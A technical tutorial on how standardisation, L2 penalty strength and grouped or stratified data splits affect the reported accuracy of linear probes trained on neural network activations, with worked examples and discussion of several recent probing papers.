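# Standardisation, L2 regularisation and data splitting in linear probe training, and their effect on reported accuracy

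## What a linear probe is and what its accuracy measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they encode a given property of the input. The property may be the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a review or the presence of a pedestrian in a picture. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. A probe can only compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so when it classifies new examples correctly, the activations must already encode the property in a fairly simple form.

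Researchers usually report the result as an accuracy. It depends on the network, but also on how they trained and tested the probe: how they divided the examples, whether and how they rescaled the activations, how strongly they penalised large weights, and how many examples they kept for the final test.

Alain and Bengio (2016) gave these classifiers their name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted probes at successive layers of image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, the standard review of the method, traces the idea to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that represent words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

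### From a statement to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. A 32-layer model therefore produces 320 activations for a ten-token sentence, and the researcher has to choose which of them to give to the probe.

Linear probes are often trained on the activation at the last token. In most language models, each position draws only on itself and the text before it, so only the last position can draw on the whole statement. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose the last token for this reason when they trained probes on 113 two-class datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In *RAPTOR*, a paper on logistic probes with a tuned penalty, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also treat the last token's activation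 as a summary of the sentence.

Suppose a researcher has 600 statements, 300 true and 300 false, and a language model with 32 layers whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. The researcher runs each statement through the model once and stores the last-token activation at every layer. This gives 32 tables, each with 600 rows and 4,096 columns, and one column of labels that all the tables share. The researcher then fits a separate probe to each table, using 384 statements for training, 96 for validation and 120 for testing, with equal numbers of true and false statements in each part.

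### Logistic regression and the L2 penalty

For an activation x, the probe computes the score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, one per coordinate of x, and b is a single intercept. It classifies the statement as true if the score is above zero. It also estimates the probability that the statement is true as 1/(1 + exp(−score)).

To fit the weights, code each label y as +1 for true and −1 for false and minimise

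L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where n is the number of training examples. The first term is the log loss, averaged over those examples. A statement with a score of zero costs log 2, about 0.69. A score of 3 on the correct side costs 0.05, and the same score on the wrong side costs 3.05, so confident mistakes dominate the sum. The second term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the sum of the squared weights. Its multiplier λ, the penalty strength, sets how much extra log loss the fit will accept in return for smaller weights. The intercept carries no penalty. This is the form that Gao and colleagues use. Some authors leave out the ½, which halves the λ that describes the same probe.

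Much probing code never mentions λ. The Python library scikit-learn has a setting C instead, and the documentation of an older release, scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, defines it as the inverse of the regularisation strength, so that a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The scale differs too, because C multiplies the sum of the losses where λ goes with their average. Dividing the formula above by λ leaves its minimum where it was and gives

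(1/(λn)) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + ½‖w‖²

The factor in front of the sum is C. So C = 1/(λn), and λ = 1/(C × n).

According to scikit-learn's current stable documentation, *LogisticRegression* uses C = 1.0 by default and applies a penalty unless the user turns it off. With 384 training statements, that default means λ = 1/384, or about 0.0026, and with 3,840 it means a λ ten times smaller. Two papers can therefore both report "C = 1" for probes trained with quite different values of λ.

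The development documentation of scikit-learn deprecates C and replaces it with a setting called alpha, which also defaults to 1.0. The objective given there averages the log loss but, in the L1 term (a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights), divides alpha by the number of examples, n. If the L2 term follows the same pattern, alpha equals 1/C, which is λ × n, so a table that listed alpha as λ would overstate λ by a factor of n.

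### The order of steps

For one layer of the running example, the work goes like this:

1. Split the 600 statements into 384, 96 and 120, and keep the same split for every layer.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the 384 training activations. These stored numbers are the scaler. Use them to standardise all three parts, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
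3. Fit one probe on the training set for each of several penalty strengths.
4. Measure each of these probes on the 96 validation statements and keep the penalty strength that does best.
5. Measure the chosen probe on the 120 test statements, once.

Researchers use the training set to fit the probe's 4,096 weights and its intercept, and the validation set to choose the penalty strength and sometimes the layer. They must not use the test set to choose anything, so that test accuracy can serve as an estimate of accuracy on new statements of the same kind. The winning probe's validation accuracy cannot serve as that estimate, because the probe was chosen for having the highest validation accuracy, which is partly due to luck.

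Kantamneni and colleagues show why step 5 matters. They tested whether sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of mostly inactive features, improve probing. Researchers can build many probes from these features. They note that choosing the best probe by test score could have led them to conclude wrongly that the new method beat the older ones. They chose by validation score instead and did not find this advantage.

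Gao and colleagues follow the same five steps with nearly the proportions of the running example (64% training, 16% validation, 20% test), but add a step before the test. Once they have chosen λ, they refit the probe on the training and validation sets together, so that it learns from every labelled example outside the test set. They also multiply λ by the ratio of the old training size to the new one, which is 384/480, or 0.8, in the running example. This keeps λ × n the same, and therefore also C, by the conversion above.

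### Why training accuracy says almost nothing

A set of labelled points is linearly separable if some linear classifier labels every point correctly. When activations have more coordinates than there are training examples, the training set is almost always linearly separable, whatever the labels mean.

Each training activation has 4,096 coordinates, and the probe has one weight per coordinate. Finding weights that give each of the 384 training statements a score of exactly +1 or −1, according to its label, means solving 384 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the activations are linearly independent, a solution exists for every possible list of labels. A researcher could therefore label each statement by coin toss and still train a probe to 100% training accuracy. On the 120 test statements, also labelled by coin toss, that probe would get about half right.

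Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. Take n points in p dimensions, in general position, which here means that no hyperplane contains more than p of them. There are 2ⁿ ways to give the points two labels. The number of those labellings that a linear classifier with an intercept can reproduce is

2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose p) ]

The proof adds points one at a time. For every separable labelling of the old points, the new point can take at least one label that keeps the whole set separable. Both labels work exactly when some hyperplane that separates the old points can pass through the new one, because a small tilt then puts the new point on either side. The labellings that allow both labels correspond to the separable labellings of the old points in one dimension fewer, and repeating the argument gives the sum.

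A straight line can separate the two classes in all 8 labellings of three points in a plane, and in 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points form a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that put each diagonal pair of corners in its own class. When n is at most p + 1, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. When n = 2(p + 1), exactly half are. With 4,096 coordinates, every labelling is separable up to 4,097 examples, and half are at 8,194. The running example has 384 examples, far below both.

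Real activations need not be in general position. For example, if a dataset contains the same statement twice with opposite labels, no linear probe can separate the classes. On the other hand, Cover's count weights all labellings equally, whereas real labels tend to align with the geometry of the activations, which makes them easier to separate than a typical random labelling.

Gao and colleagues standardised the training activations from 28 layers on each of six datasets. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, with penalties too weak to stop it from fitting every training example. It reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 combinations of layer and dataset, ranging from 22 of 28 layers on CounterFact, a set of factual claims, to all 28 on a set of sarcastic and sincere headlines. A second algorithm, the perceptron, reached zero training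 error in 144 combinations.

The fitting routine warned in a fair number of runs that it had not converged, so they treat the count as a diagnostic rather than proof. This matters less for the 152 than for the other 16. If a classifier makes no training errors, the training data are separable whether or not the routine converged, but remaining errors may mean only that it stopped too early. If anything, 152 is an undercount. The appendix describing the check gives neither the model nor the training-set sizes, so it is unclear how much of the result follows from dimension alone.

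Separability also explains why the formula includes a penalty. If some w and b classify every training statement correctly, doubling both moves every score further to the correct side and lowers the log loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss towards zero while the weights grow without limit, so no best probe exists without a penalty. Any λ above zero gives a finite solution, provided that both classes occur in the training set. A strong penalty may leave some training statements on the wrong side, which reduces training accuracy below 100% by an amount that depends heavily on λ.

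Some early layers of the image networks that Alain and Bengio studied have millions of features. They warned that a probe that merely overfits such a layer gives "entirely meaningless" measurements. They recommended reducing the number of features and thought the validation loss was more meaningful to watch than the training loss.

### Accuracy, chance level and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. If it gets 108 of 120 test statements right, its accuracy is 90%.

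Whether 90% is good depends on the chance level, which is the accuracy reachable without using the activations, for example by always naming the most common class. Here the chance level is 50%. If 108 of the 120 test statements had been true, always answering "true" would also have scored 90%, and the probe would have done no better than chance.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, with ties counting half. Of the 120 test statements, 60 are true and 60 are false, which gives 3,600 pairs of one true and one false statement. If the true statement has the higher score in 3,420 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. Scores unrelated to the labels give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the class proportions.

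A probe's AUROC and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose half the statements in a test set are true, and a probe scores every false statement between 1 and 2 and every true one between 2 and 3. Its AUROC is 1.0, but its accuracy is 50%, because it classifies every statement with a score above zero as true. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the statements, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. Kantamneni and colleagues report AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold, and Gao and colleagues report accuracy, so the two papers' results can't be compared directly.

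### Three things behind one number

Belinkov writes probe performance as a function of the probe, the probing dataset, the network and its training data. When interpreting a single reported accuracy, it is easier to group the influences into what the layer encodes, how the researcher fitted the probe, and which examples happened to be in the test set.

Most people use a linear probe to learn about a layer, and its accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the class from that layer, not how much information the layer holds. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into object classes. The probes' error on validation images was 99% at the input and fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block. A later layer computes everything from the pixels, so it cannot hold more information about the photograph than they did. The error fell because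 the class became easier to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same kind of data printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let someone recognise the lion in time to escape.

A linear probe that scores at chance does not show that the property is missing. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) explain that when they call visual information absent from part of a model, they mean that it is not linearly encoded there. High probe accuracy is also no evidence that the network uses the property. The same paper reports cases in which probes detected a concept well but the model still answered questions about it wrongly.

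A probe's accuracy also does not show that the network learned the property during training. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. For this reason, some of the studies that Belinkov reviews compare their probes with probes on a randomly initialised copy of the network, a stricter baseline than chance level.

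The second influence, the fitting, can change accuracy even when the activations stay the same. Gao and colleagues compared probes on the same activations and splits. Tuning λ on the validation set, instead of leaving it at 1/n, raised test accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average over layers, models and datasets. By the conversion above, λ = 1/n corresponds to scikit-learn's default of C = 1.

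Belinkov describes the control tasks of John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which replace the real labels with random ones that a probe can only memorise. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity, which is an argument for using linear probes even where a more flexible classifier scores higher. Control tasks work best for properties of single words, where the same word can appear in both the training and test sets with the same random label. It is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

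The third influence on accuracy is which examples are in the test set. Another random split of the same 600 statements would put a different 120 in the test set, some easier and some harder, so accuracy would change even with the same layer and recipe. In the running example, each test statement is worth 0.83 percentage points, so two layers that score 90.0% and 90.8% differ by one correct answer. Gao and colleagues repeat their whole procedure on five splits and report the mean.

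## Splitting the examples: related items and class proportions

The simplest way to divide 600 statements into training, validation and test sets is to shuffle them and assign each one separately. This row-wise split treats every row of the activation table as unrelated to the others, but many probing datasets contain related rows, such as sentences that differ by one word, several claims about one city, or hundreds of tokens from one speaker. A row-wise split puts some related rows in the training set and others in the test set, so the probe can classify a test example by its resemblance to a training example. This is a form of leakage, the use of information from the test examples in fitting or choosing the probe.

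A grouped split keeps related examples from being divided between training, validation and test. The researcher decides which examples belong together and assigns each whole group to one of the three parts. A stratified split gives every part the same share of each class, which prevents chance differences in class proportions.

### What has to stay together

The right grouping depends on the claim the accuracy is meant to support. To claim that a probe detects truth in statements about new subjects, a researcher has to put all the statements about a given subject in the same part of the split.

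The clearest case is the contrast pair, two prompts that share most of their wording but differ in the property of interest, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used 500 explicit and 500 implicit pairs to study how a small language model represents a preference for short-term or long-term outcomes. Its probes reached 99.2% accuracy at layer 26. With data like these, a researcher should shuffle the pairs rather than the individual prompts.

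Suppose the 600 statements in the running example are 300 pairs, each with one true and one false statement about the same subject. Assigning 192 pairs to training, 48 to validation and 60 to testing gives the same 384, 96 and 120 statements as before. Exactly half the statements in each part are true, so the split is already stratified.

Tokens from the same text should also stay in the same split. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trains small sequence models on tasks in which every position has its own label. In the parity task, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the label at each position gives the parity of the string so far. The training set has 50,000 strings of 40 positions, or two million labelled positions, and there are 5,000 test strings for each length tested. To fit a probe, researchers usually flatten such data into one table with a row for each position. They need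 to split the data by string before flattening it. Otherwise, position 17 of a string could end up in the training set and position 18 in the test set, although the inputs for the two activations share 17 tokens.

Splitting by string still leaves some overlap between the training and test data in a task like this. There are only 1,024 binary strings of length ten, so each one begins about 49 of 50,000 random strings. If the activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, the activations at the first ten positions of almost any test string have exact copies in the training data. In strings of length 40, that is a quarter of all positions. Reporting accuracy by position would show whether the probe does worse at later positions, where the sequence of tokens so far does not appear in the training data.

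For speech, the natural group is the speaker. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, probed Gemma-4-12B on 4,620 recordings from TIMIT, a corpus of read English speech. The model cuts audio into 40-millisecond tokens, which gave 357,008 in total. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts, or folds, and testing on each in turn after training on the other four. Wherever the task allowed it, they kept all of a speaker's recordings in one fold. When groups nest, splitting by the largest is enough. Here, keeping a speaker's recordings together also keeps the tokens of each recording together, because each recording has only one speaker.

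A group can also consist of repeated trials on one text. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to a language model's activations to disturb its processing of one sentence in a nine-sentence passage, then trained a probe to identify that sentence. For each random seed, they built 40 passages and disturbed each sentence once, giving 360 trials. The nine trials of a passage share their text and their added vector, so Rubin and colleagues kept them in one fold. They trained each probe on 288 trials from 32 passages and tested it on the 72 trials from the other eight.

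Rubin and colleagues disclose that, even with this grouping, sentences can recur across folds, because each passage takes its nine from a pool of 100. The 19 concepts behind half of the added vectors can recur too. If the passages are independent draws, a given sentence has a 0.91³², or about 5%, chance of being missing from all 32 training passages, so about 95% of the sentences in a test passage have already occurred in training, alongside different sentences. This probably does little harm, because every passage occurs with all nine answers and a sentence alone gives no hint of the right one. But as Rubin and colleagues point out, the scores do not measure performance on unseen sentence pools or concepts.

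In a second experiment, Rubin and colleagues tested randomly initialised networks as well as a trained one, using separate pools of sentences for training and testing. With the strongest disturbance, probes on the random networks reached 31.5% accuracy right after the list, against a chance level of 11.1%. The researchers then fitted probes in the same way, froze them and applied them to fresh text. Accuracy was 20.6% to 28.9% when the new sentences had numbers and 11.1% to 12.2% when they did not. Removing the numbers also shortened the input, so the numbering may not fully explain the difference. A split can only test generalisation to variation that it separates between the training and test sets. Every list in both sets was numbered, so this split could not test whether the probes worked without numbers.

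### How a relative changes the score

The effect of a relative on a test score follows from the loss function in the previous section. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, and solving for w gives

w = C Σᵢ qᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability that the fitted probe gives to the wrong label of training example i. The score of a new activation x is therefore

w·x + b = C Σᵢ qᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x) + b

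Each training example adds a term to the score proportional to the inner product of its activation with x. A positive product moves the score towards that example's label. In the running example, after standardisation, the inner product of a training activation with itself averages 4,096, and its inner product with a different training activation averages about −11. A near-copy of the test statement in the training set can therefore affect the score more than many unrelated statements combined.

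A simple model shows when it does. Suppose each activation is t + y·d. The vector t is common to all statements about one subject, and d separates true statements from false ones. Suppose also that the t vectors of different subjects are at right angles to each other and to d, and that the penalty is strong enough to keep every q close to ½. For a test statement with label y, every unrelated training statement then contributes ‖d‖² in the correct direction. A relative contributes the same, plus ‖t‖² if it has the same label as the test statement, or minus ‖t‖² if it has the opposite label. Leaving out the intercept and a constant factor, the score with one relative among n training examples is

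y(n‖d‖² + ‖t‖²) if the relative has the same label,

y(n‖d‖² − ‖t‖²) if it has the opposite label.

Leakage therefore pushes a test statement towards the correct answer if its relative in the training set has the same label, and towards the wrong one if the labels differ. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the layer encodes the property. With 384 training statements, an opposite-label relative reverses a correct answer only if t is about 20 times as long as d, since √384 is 19.6. This is unlikely at a layer where truth is easy to extract, but quite possible at one where it is only weakly encoded.

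The difference is easiest to see when d is zero, so that the activations contain nothing about truth. If the 300 pairs are split row by row, with stratification, the training set receives 192 of the 300 true statements and 192 of the 300 false ones, so 64% of test statements have their partner in the training set. The probe gets all of those wrong and about half of the remaining 36% right, for an accuracy of 18%. If the two members of each pair are instead paraphrases with the same label, the probe gets the 64% right and about half of the rest, for an accuracy of 82%. A pair-level split would give about 50% in both cases, which is the correct result for such a layer.

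Larger groups produce the same effect in a weaker form. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and six of them go into the training set, four true and two false. The remaining four are then one true and three false. A probe that has learned to treat "India" as a sign of truth gets one of those four right. If a group has m true and m false statements, and we pick one true statement, another chosen at random from the same group is true with probability (m−1)/(2m−1). This is 0 for pairs, 44% for groups of ten and 49.5% for groups of a hundred.

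A truth probe can score well below 50% on balanced data, where one might expect a useless probe to score 50%, because the training and test sets aren't independent. Both come from the same collection, so a surplus of true statements about a subject in one set means a shortage in the other. Rubin and colleagues' nine trials per passage would have the same problem under a row-wise split, since no two trials from the same passage share a right answer.

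Same-label leakage is harder to notice than accuracy far below chance, because it makes the results look better. The dialect labels used by Rahul and colleagues show how large the effect could be. TIMIT assigns each speaker to one of eight dialect regions, so all of a speaker's recordings have the same label. When the training and test sets had no speakers in common, the best dialect probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.25, against 0.035 for always predicting the most common region. (F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the probe finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes.) But a probe trained on other recordings of the same speakers could identify the speaker of a new recording with 99.7% accuracy at layer 6. Under a row-wise split, a dialect probe could in effect identify the speaker and predict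 the region learned from that speaker's other recordings. With 3,840 coordinates and only 462 speakers, a linear probe has more than enough capacity to do this.

Rahul and colleagues did not report a row-wise dialect score, so we can only guess the size of this effect, but it could easily exceed the differences between layers they set out to measure. However, grouping by speaker does not always lower accuracy. Recorded gender is also constant for each speaker, and the gender probe still reached a macro-F1 of 0.998 on speakers who were not in its training data.

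Related statements also need to stay together when the researcher splits off a validation set. If a training statement has an opposite-label relative in the validation set, validation accuracy favours penalties strong enough to stop the probe from relying on the subject. If the relative has the same label, validation accuracy favours penalties that are too weak. In both cases, the researcher chooses the penalty strength using relatives of training statements, which new subjects will not have.

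### Row-wise and grouped accuracy on the same data

Gao and colleagues ran both kinds of split on two datasets of factual claims, CounterFact and Cities. For the grouped version, they kept all statements about the same subject together in CounterFact, and all statements about the same city together in Cities. They set aside 20% of the groups for testing and 20% of the remaining groups for validation. Both versions used the same six language models and five random splits.

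They compared their tuned logistic probe with two other methods: xRFM, a non-linear classifier, and GCS, which represents a concept as a distribution over directions. The table gives percentage accuracy on CounterFact, averaged over the six models. The row-wise figures are averages of the published results for each model.

| Method | Best layer, row-wise | Best layer, grouped | All layers, row-wise | All layers, grouped |
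|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned logistic probe | 84.3 | 85.8 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| xRFM | 82.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| GCS | 82.5 | 83.0 | 71.7 | 72.6 |

Accuracy rose for all three methods with grouped splits, which are usually expected to lower it because they remove the unfair advantage of having related items in both the training and test sets. The tuned probe gained 1.5 points at the best layer and 4.0 points on average over layers. The average gain is several times its standard deviation across the five grouped splits (0.6 points), so chance variation between splits is unlikely to explain it.

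The most likely explanation is that related statements in CounterFact often have opposite labels. Each record in the original dataset gives a subject with a correct and an incorrect answer, so a true-or-false dataset made from it can easily contain both a true and a false statement about the same subject. This is an inference, because Gao and colleagues do not explain the rise or say how many true and false statements each subject has.

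Several results fit this explanation. Accuracy averaged over all layers rose more than accuracy at the best layer, as one would expect if opposite-label relatives do most damage where truth is hard to extract. The same happened on Cities, where the tuned probe's average over layers rose from 92.3% with row-wise splitting to 94.0% with grouped splitting, while its accuracy at the best layer was about 99.3% and 99.4%. xRFM gained the most on CounterFact, which also fits, because a non-linear classifier has more freedom to learn the peculiarities of single subjects.

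However, Gao and colleagues refit only their own tuned probe on the training and validation sets combined. Under a row-wise split, more test statements therefore have a related statement in that probe's training data than in xRFM's, and this alone should have made the tuned probe lose more accuracy than xRFM when the split was grouped. The description of the grouped split also doesn't mention stratification, so the class proportions may have differed between the two versions.

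A researcher can easily check this explanation by counting, for each test statement in the row-wise split, how many training statements are about the same subject and how many of those have the same label as the test statement. If the explanation is right, accuracy should be lowest when most of those training statements have the opposite label. It should be close to the grouped-split accuracy when there are no training statements about the same subject.

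Whatever the cause, the choice of split changed the comparison between methods. With a row-wise split, the tuned probe led xRFM on CounterFact by 1.94 points at the best layer. With a grouped split, it led by 0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.61. This affects the paper's overall comparison, because the tuned probe's 0.28-point lead over xRFM across all six datasets comes entirely from CounterFact. On the other five datasets together, xRFM is ahead by about 0.05 points, which is practically a tie. Matching a more complicated method is still a good result for a logistic probe, but the row-wise figures alone would have suggested that the probe was slightly better.

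### What stratification does to test accuracy

Suppose a probe classifies true statements correctly with probability a₁ and false ones with probability a₀. If these differ, its test accuracy depends partly on how many true statements happen to be in the test set.

Let p be the share of true statements in the population, and let the researcher draw n test statements at random. The number of true ones, K, then varies from draw to draw with variance np(1−p). Given K, the expected accuracy is

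(K a₁ + (n − K) a₀)/n = a₀ + (K/n)(a₁ − a₀)

so the varying class mix adds

p(1−p)(a₁ − a₀)²/n

to the variance of test accuracy. The rest of the variance comes from which true and which false statements enter the test set, and averages

[p a₁(1−a₁) + (1−p) a₀(1−a₀)]/n

Stratification fixes K at np. This removes the first of these terms and leaves the other as it was.

Stratification usually reduces the standard error only slightly. With p = 0.5, a₁ = 0.9, a₀ = 0.6 and n = 120, the class mix contributes 0.0225/120 to the variance and the choice of statements within each class contributes 0.165/120. Stratification removes the first term, which lowers the standard error from 3.95 to 3.71 percentage points, or by about 6%, even though the probe is far more accurate on one class than on the other. If a₁ and a₀ are equal, stratification does not reduce the standard error at all. The calculation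 assumes independent draws. When a researcher takes 120 statements from a fixed collection of 600, the class mix varies a little less, so stratification removes less variance.

Stratification matters more when one class is rare. If 10% of examples are positive and the test set has 20 examples drawn independently, the chance that it contains no positives is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the 20 are instead drawn without replacement from 100 examples, exactly ten of them positive, the chance is 9.5%. Without positives in the test set, accuracy on positives and AUROC are both undefined, because there are no positive examples to classify or rank. A stratified split guarantees two positives, so both measures are defined, but they are imprecise, since accuracy on positives can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

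When there are many classes, a fold may lack a rare class even with stratification. Rahul and colleagues probed for 57 speech sounds and computed macro-F1 over the same list of classes in every fold. Otherwise, the average for a fold without a difficult sound would cover fewer classes and could be higher for that reason alone.

Changing how the data are split cannot add a class that is missing from them. When Jiang labelled tokens of Python code by their bracket count, only 7 of the 16 possible values occurred in 2,000 chunks of code. Jiang therefore reports both ordinary accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. The two differed by up to 55 percentage points.

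### Stratification and the training set

Class proportions also affect the fit. The intercept b has no penalty, so setting the derivative of the loss with respect to b to zero makes the probe's predicted probabilities of "true", summed over the training set, equal the number of true training statements. Too many true statements in the training set therefore bias the probe towards "true". If the collection is fixed, the rest of it then has too few true statements, so the bias tends to be in the wrong direction for the test set.

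Leave-one-out testing is the extreme case of this. The researcher trains on all examples except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every example. On the 300 true and 300 false statements, a predictor that ignores the activations and always outputs the most common class in its training set scores 0%. When the researcher leaves out a true statement, 299 true and 300 false ones remain, so the predictor outputs "false". When the researcher leaves out a false statement, the predictor outputs "true".

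A logistic probe with a very strong penalty behaves the same way, because its weights shrink to almost zero and only the intercept is left. The intercept is log(299/300), or about −0.003, when the left-out statement is true and +0.003 when it is false. Pooling the 600 scores and computing AUROC also gives 0, because every true statement scores lower than every false one. A researcher who probes a layer with no signal may therefore find an accuracy far below chance and suspect a bug in the labels, when the cause is the testing scheme.

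Unstratified random splits show a milder version of this. Suppose 120 of the 600 statements are drawn at random for testing, and the predictor names the majority class of the other 480. The number of true test statements has a standard deviation of about 4.9, and any departure from 60 lowers the predictor's accuracy, which averages about 46.7%. Stratification removes this bias by keeping the training set balanced, as does leaving out one true and one false statement at a time. If the data consist of contrast pairs, leaving out a whole pair also solves the problem of related items.

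### Combining grouping and stratification

How hard it is to satisfy both requirements depends on how the labels are distributed within groups.

If every group has the same mix of classes, a grouped split is automatically stratified. This is true of contrast pairs and of the passages used by Rubin and colleagues. Each passage has nine trials, one for each of the nine answers, so eight test passages always give eight trials per answer.

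If each group belongs to a single class, the researcher should stratify the groups by class. This helps more than stratifying single examples, because the class mix now depends on a small number of groups. Suppose the test set of 120 consists of 12 subjects, each with ten statements that share a label. If subjects are drawn at random, the class mix adds p(1−p)(a₁ − a₀)²/12 to the variance, ten times as much as when single statements are drawn at random. For class accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, and assuming that errors within a class are otherwise independent, the standard error is 5.7 points. Choosing six subjects with true statements and six with false ones lowers it to 3.7 points, a 35% reduction, compared with 6% from stratifying single statements.

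When groups differ in both size and class mix, it may be impossible to keep every group whole and give each fold the same class proportions, so software looks for a good compromise. Scikit-learn's StratifiedGroupKFold starts with the groups whose class counts are most uneven and assigns each group to the fold that keeps class proportions most even across folds. Researchers should still print the class counts of every fold, because one large group can leave the folds uneven.

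If keeping related examples in the same split conflicts with preserving class proportions, grouping should generally come first. A researcher can see an uneven class mix in the counts and correct for much of it afterwards. Leakage between related examples is much harder to remove once the probe has trained on them.

The correction is to measure accuracy on each class separately and combine the results as p·a₁ + (1−p)·a₀, where p is the intended proportion of true statements and a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies on true and false statements. Suppose a grouped test set has 80 true and 40 false statements, and the probe gets 72 and 24 of them right. Its raw accuracy is 80%, but its class accuracies are 90% and 60%, so the estimate for a balanced population is 75%. The standard error is about 4.2 points, compared with 3.7 for a test set with 60 of each, so the uneven split makes the estimate less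 precise but does not bias it. This correction applies only to the test set. If the training set is also uneven, the intercept will still be biased towards its larger class.

A rare class may occur in only a few groups. If all the positive examples come from three subjects, a five-fold grouped split would leave at least two test folds without any. The researcher can use three folds instead, or collect examples from more subjects. Splitting each subject's examples across folds would produce higher scores, but those scores would reflect how well the probe recognises those three subjects. Even with three folds, there are only three independent cases of the positive class, however many rows they contribute.

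Sometimes the label is also the grouping variable. Rahul and colleagues could not use different speakers for training and testing in the speaker identification task, because a probe cannot identify a speaker who never appeared in training. They made an exception for this task, stratified the recordings by speaker, and described the 99.7% as accuracy among known speakers. This is the right solution, as long as no one compares that figure with the other tasks' scores, which were measured on unseen speakers. All tokens from one recording still have to go in the same split, which they did here because each recording contributed only one averaged activation.

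An example can also belong to more than one group, such as a speaker and a text. Every TIMIT speaker reads the same two sentences, so a split by speaker still puts recordings of identical text in both the training and test sets. Grouping by text as well would link all the speakers into a single group. In a case like this, the researcher can drop the shared sentences, or test only on recordings in which both the speaker and the text are new and discard those in which only one is new.

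The passages of Rubin and colleagues have the same problem. Two random draws of nine sentences from a pool of 100 share at least one sentence about 59% of the time, so 40 passages are almost certainly all linked, directly or through other passages, and can't be divided into training and test sets with no sentences in common. In their second experiment, Rubin and colleagues divided the pool of sentences first, then built the training passages from one half and the test passages from the other. Researchers who generate their own data can nearly always do this by splitting the subjects, sentences or templates before combining them into examples.

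## Standardising activations and why their scale matters

After splitting the examples, the researcher has to decide whether to train the probe on the activations as the network computed them or to rescale them first. The usual form of rescaling is standardisation. If coordinate j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ over the training examples, standardisation replaces its raw value xⱼ with

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ)/sⱼ

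Every coordinate then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training set. A coordinate that never varies in training would cause a division by zero, so Gao and colleagues set its sⱼ to 1.

Studies differ in whether they standardise activations. Theodoridis and colleagues standardised those of their vision-language models, but note that most earlier researchers, including Alain and Bengio, trained probes on raw activations. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), which trains probes to detect misaligned reasoning in a GPT-2-sized model, standardises activations so that accuracy reflects their geometry rather than differences in scale between coordinates.

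### What standardising cannot change

Substituting xⱼ = μⱼ + sⱼzⱼ into the score of a probe on raw activations gives

w·x + b = Σⱼ (sⱼwⱼ)zⱼ + (b + Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ)

A probe on standardised activations with weights vⱼ = sⱼwⱼ and intercept c = b + Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ therefore gives every example the same score as the raw probe. The substitution also works in reverse. As Theodoridis and colleagues point out, classes that are linearly separable in one version of the activations are also linearly separable in the other.

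Standardising can still change accuracy, because it changes which of these classifiers the fitting procedure finds. It does this through the L2 penalty and through the solver, the algorithm that searches for the best weights.

### How scale changes the penalty

Since wⱼ = vⱼ/sⱼ, the penalty on the raw weights is

(λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ² = ½ Σⱼ (λ/sⱼ²) vⱼ²

An L2 penalty of strength λ on raw weights equals a penalty of strength λ/sⱼ² on the standardised weight of coordinate j, where sⱼ is that coordinate's standard deviation. Coordinates with high variance therefore receive a weaker penalty. Suppose the probe's score must change by 1 for each standard deviation of a coordinate. If the standard deviation is 10, a raw weight of 0.1 is enough, and its square is 0.01. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the raw weight has to be 10, and its square is 100. The penalty is then 10,000 times as large for the same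 contribution to the score.

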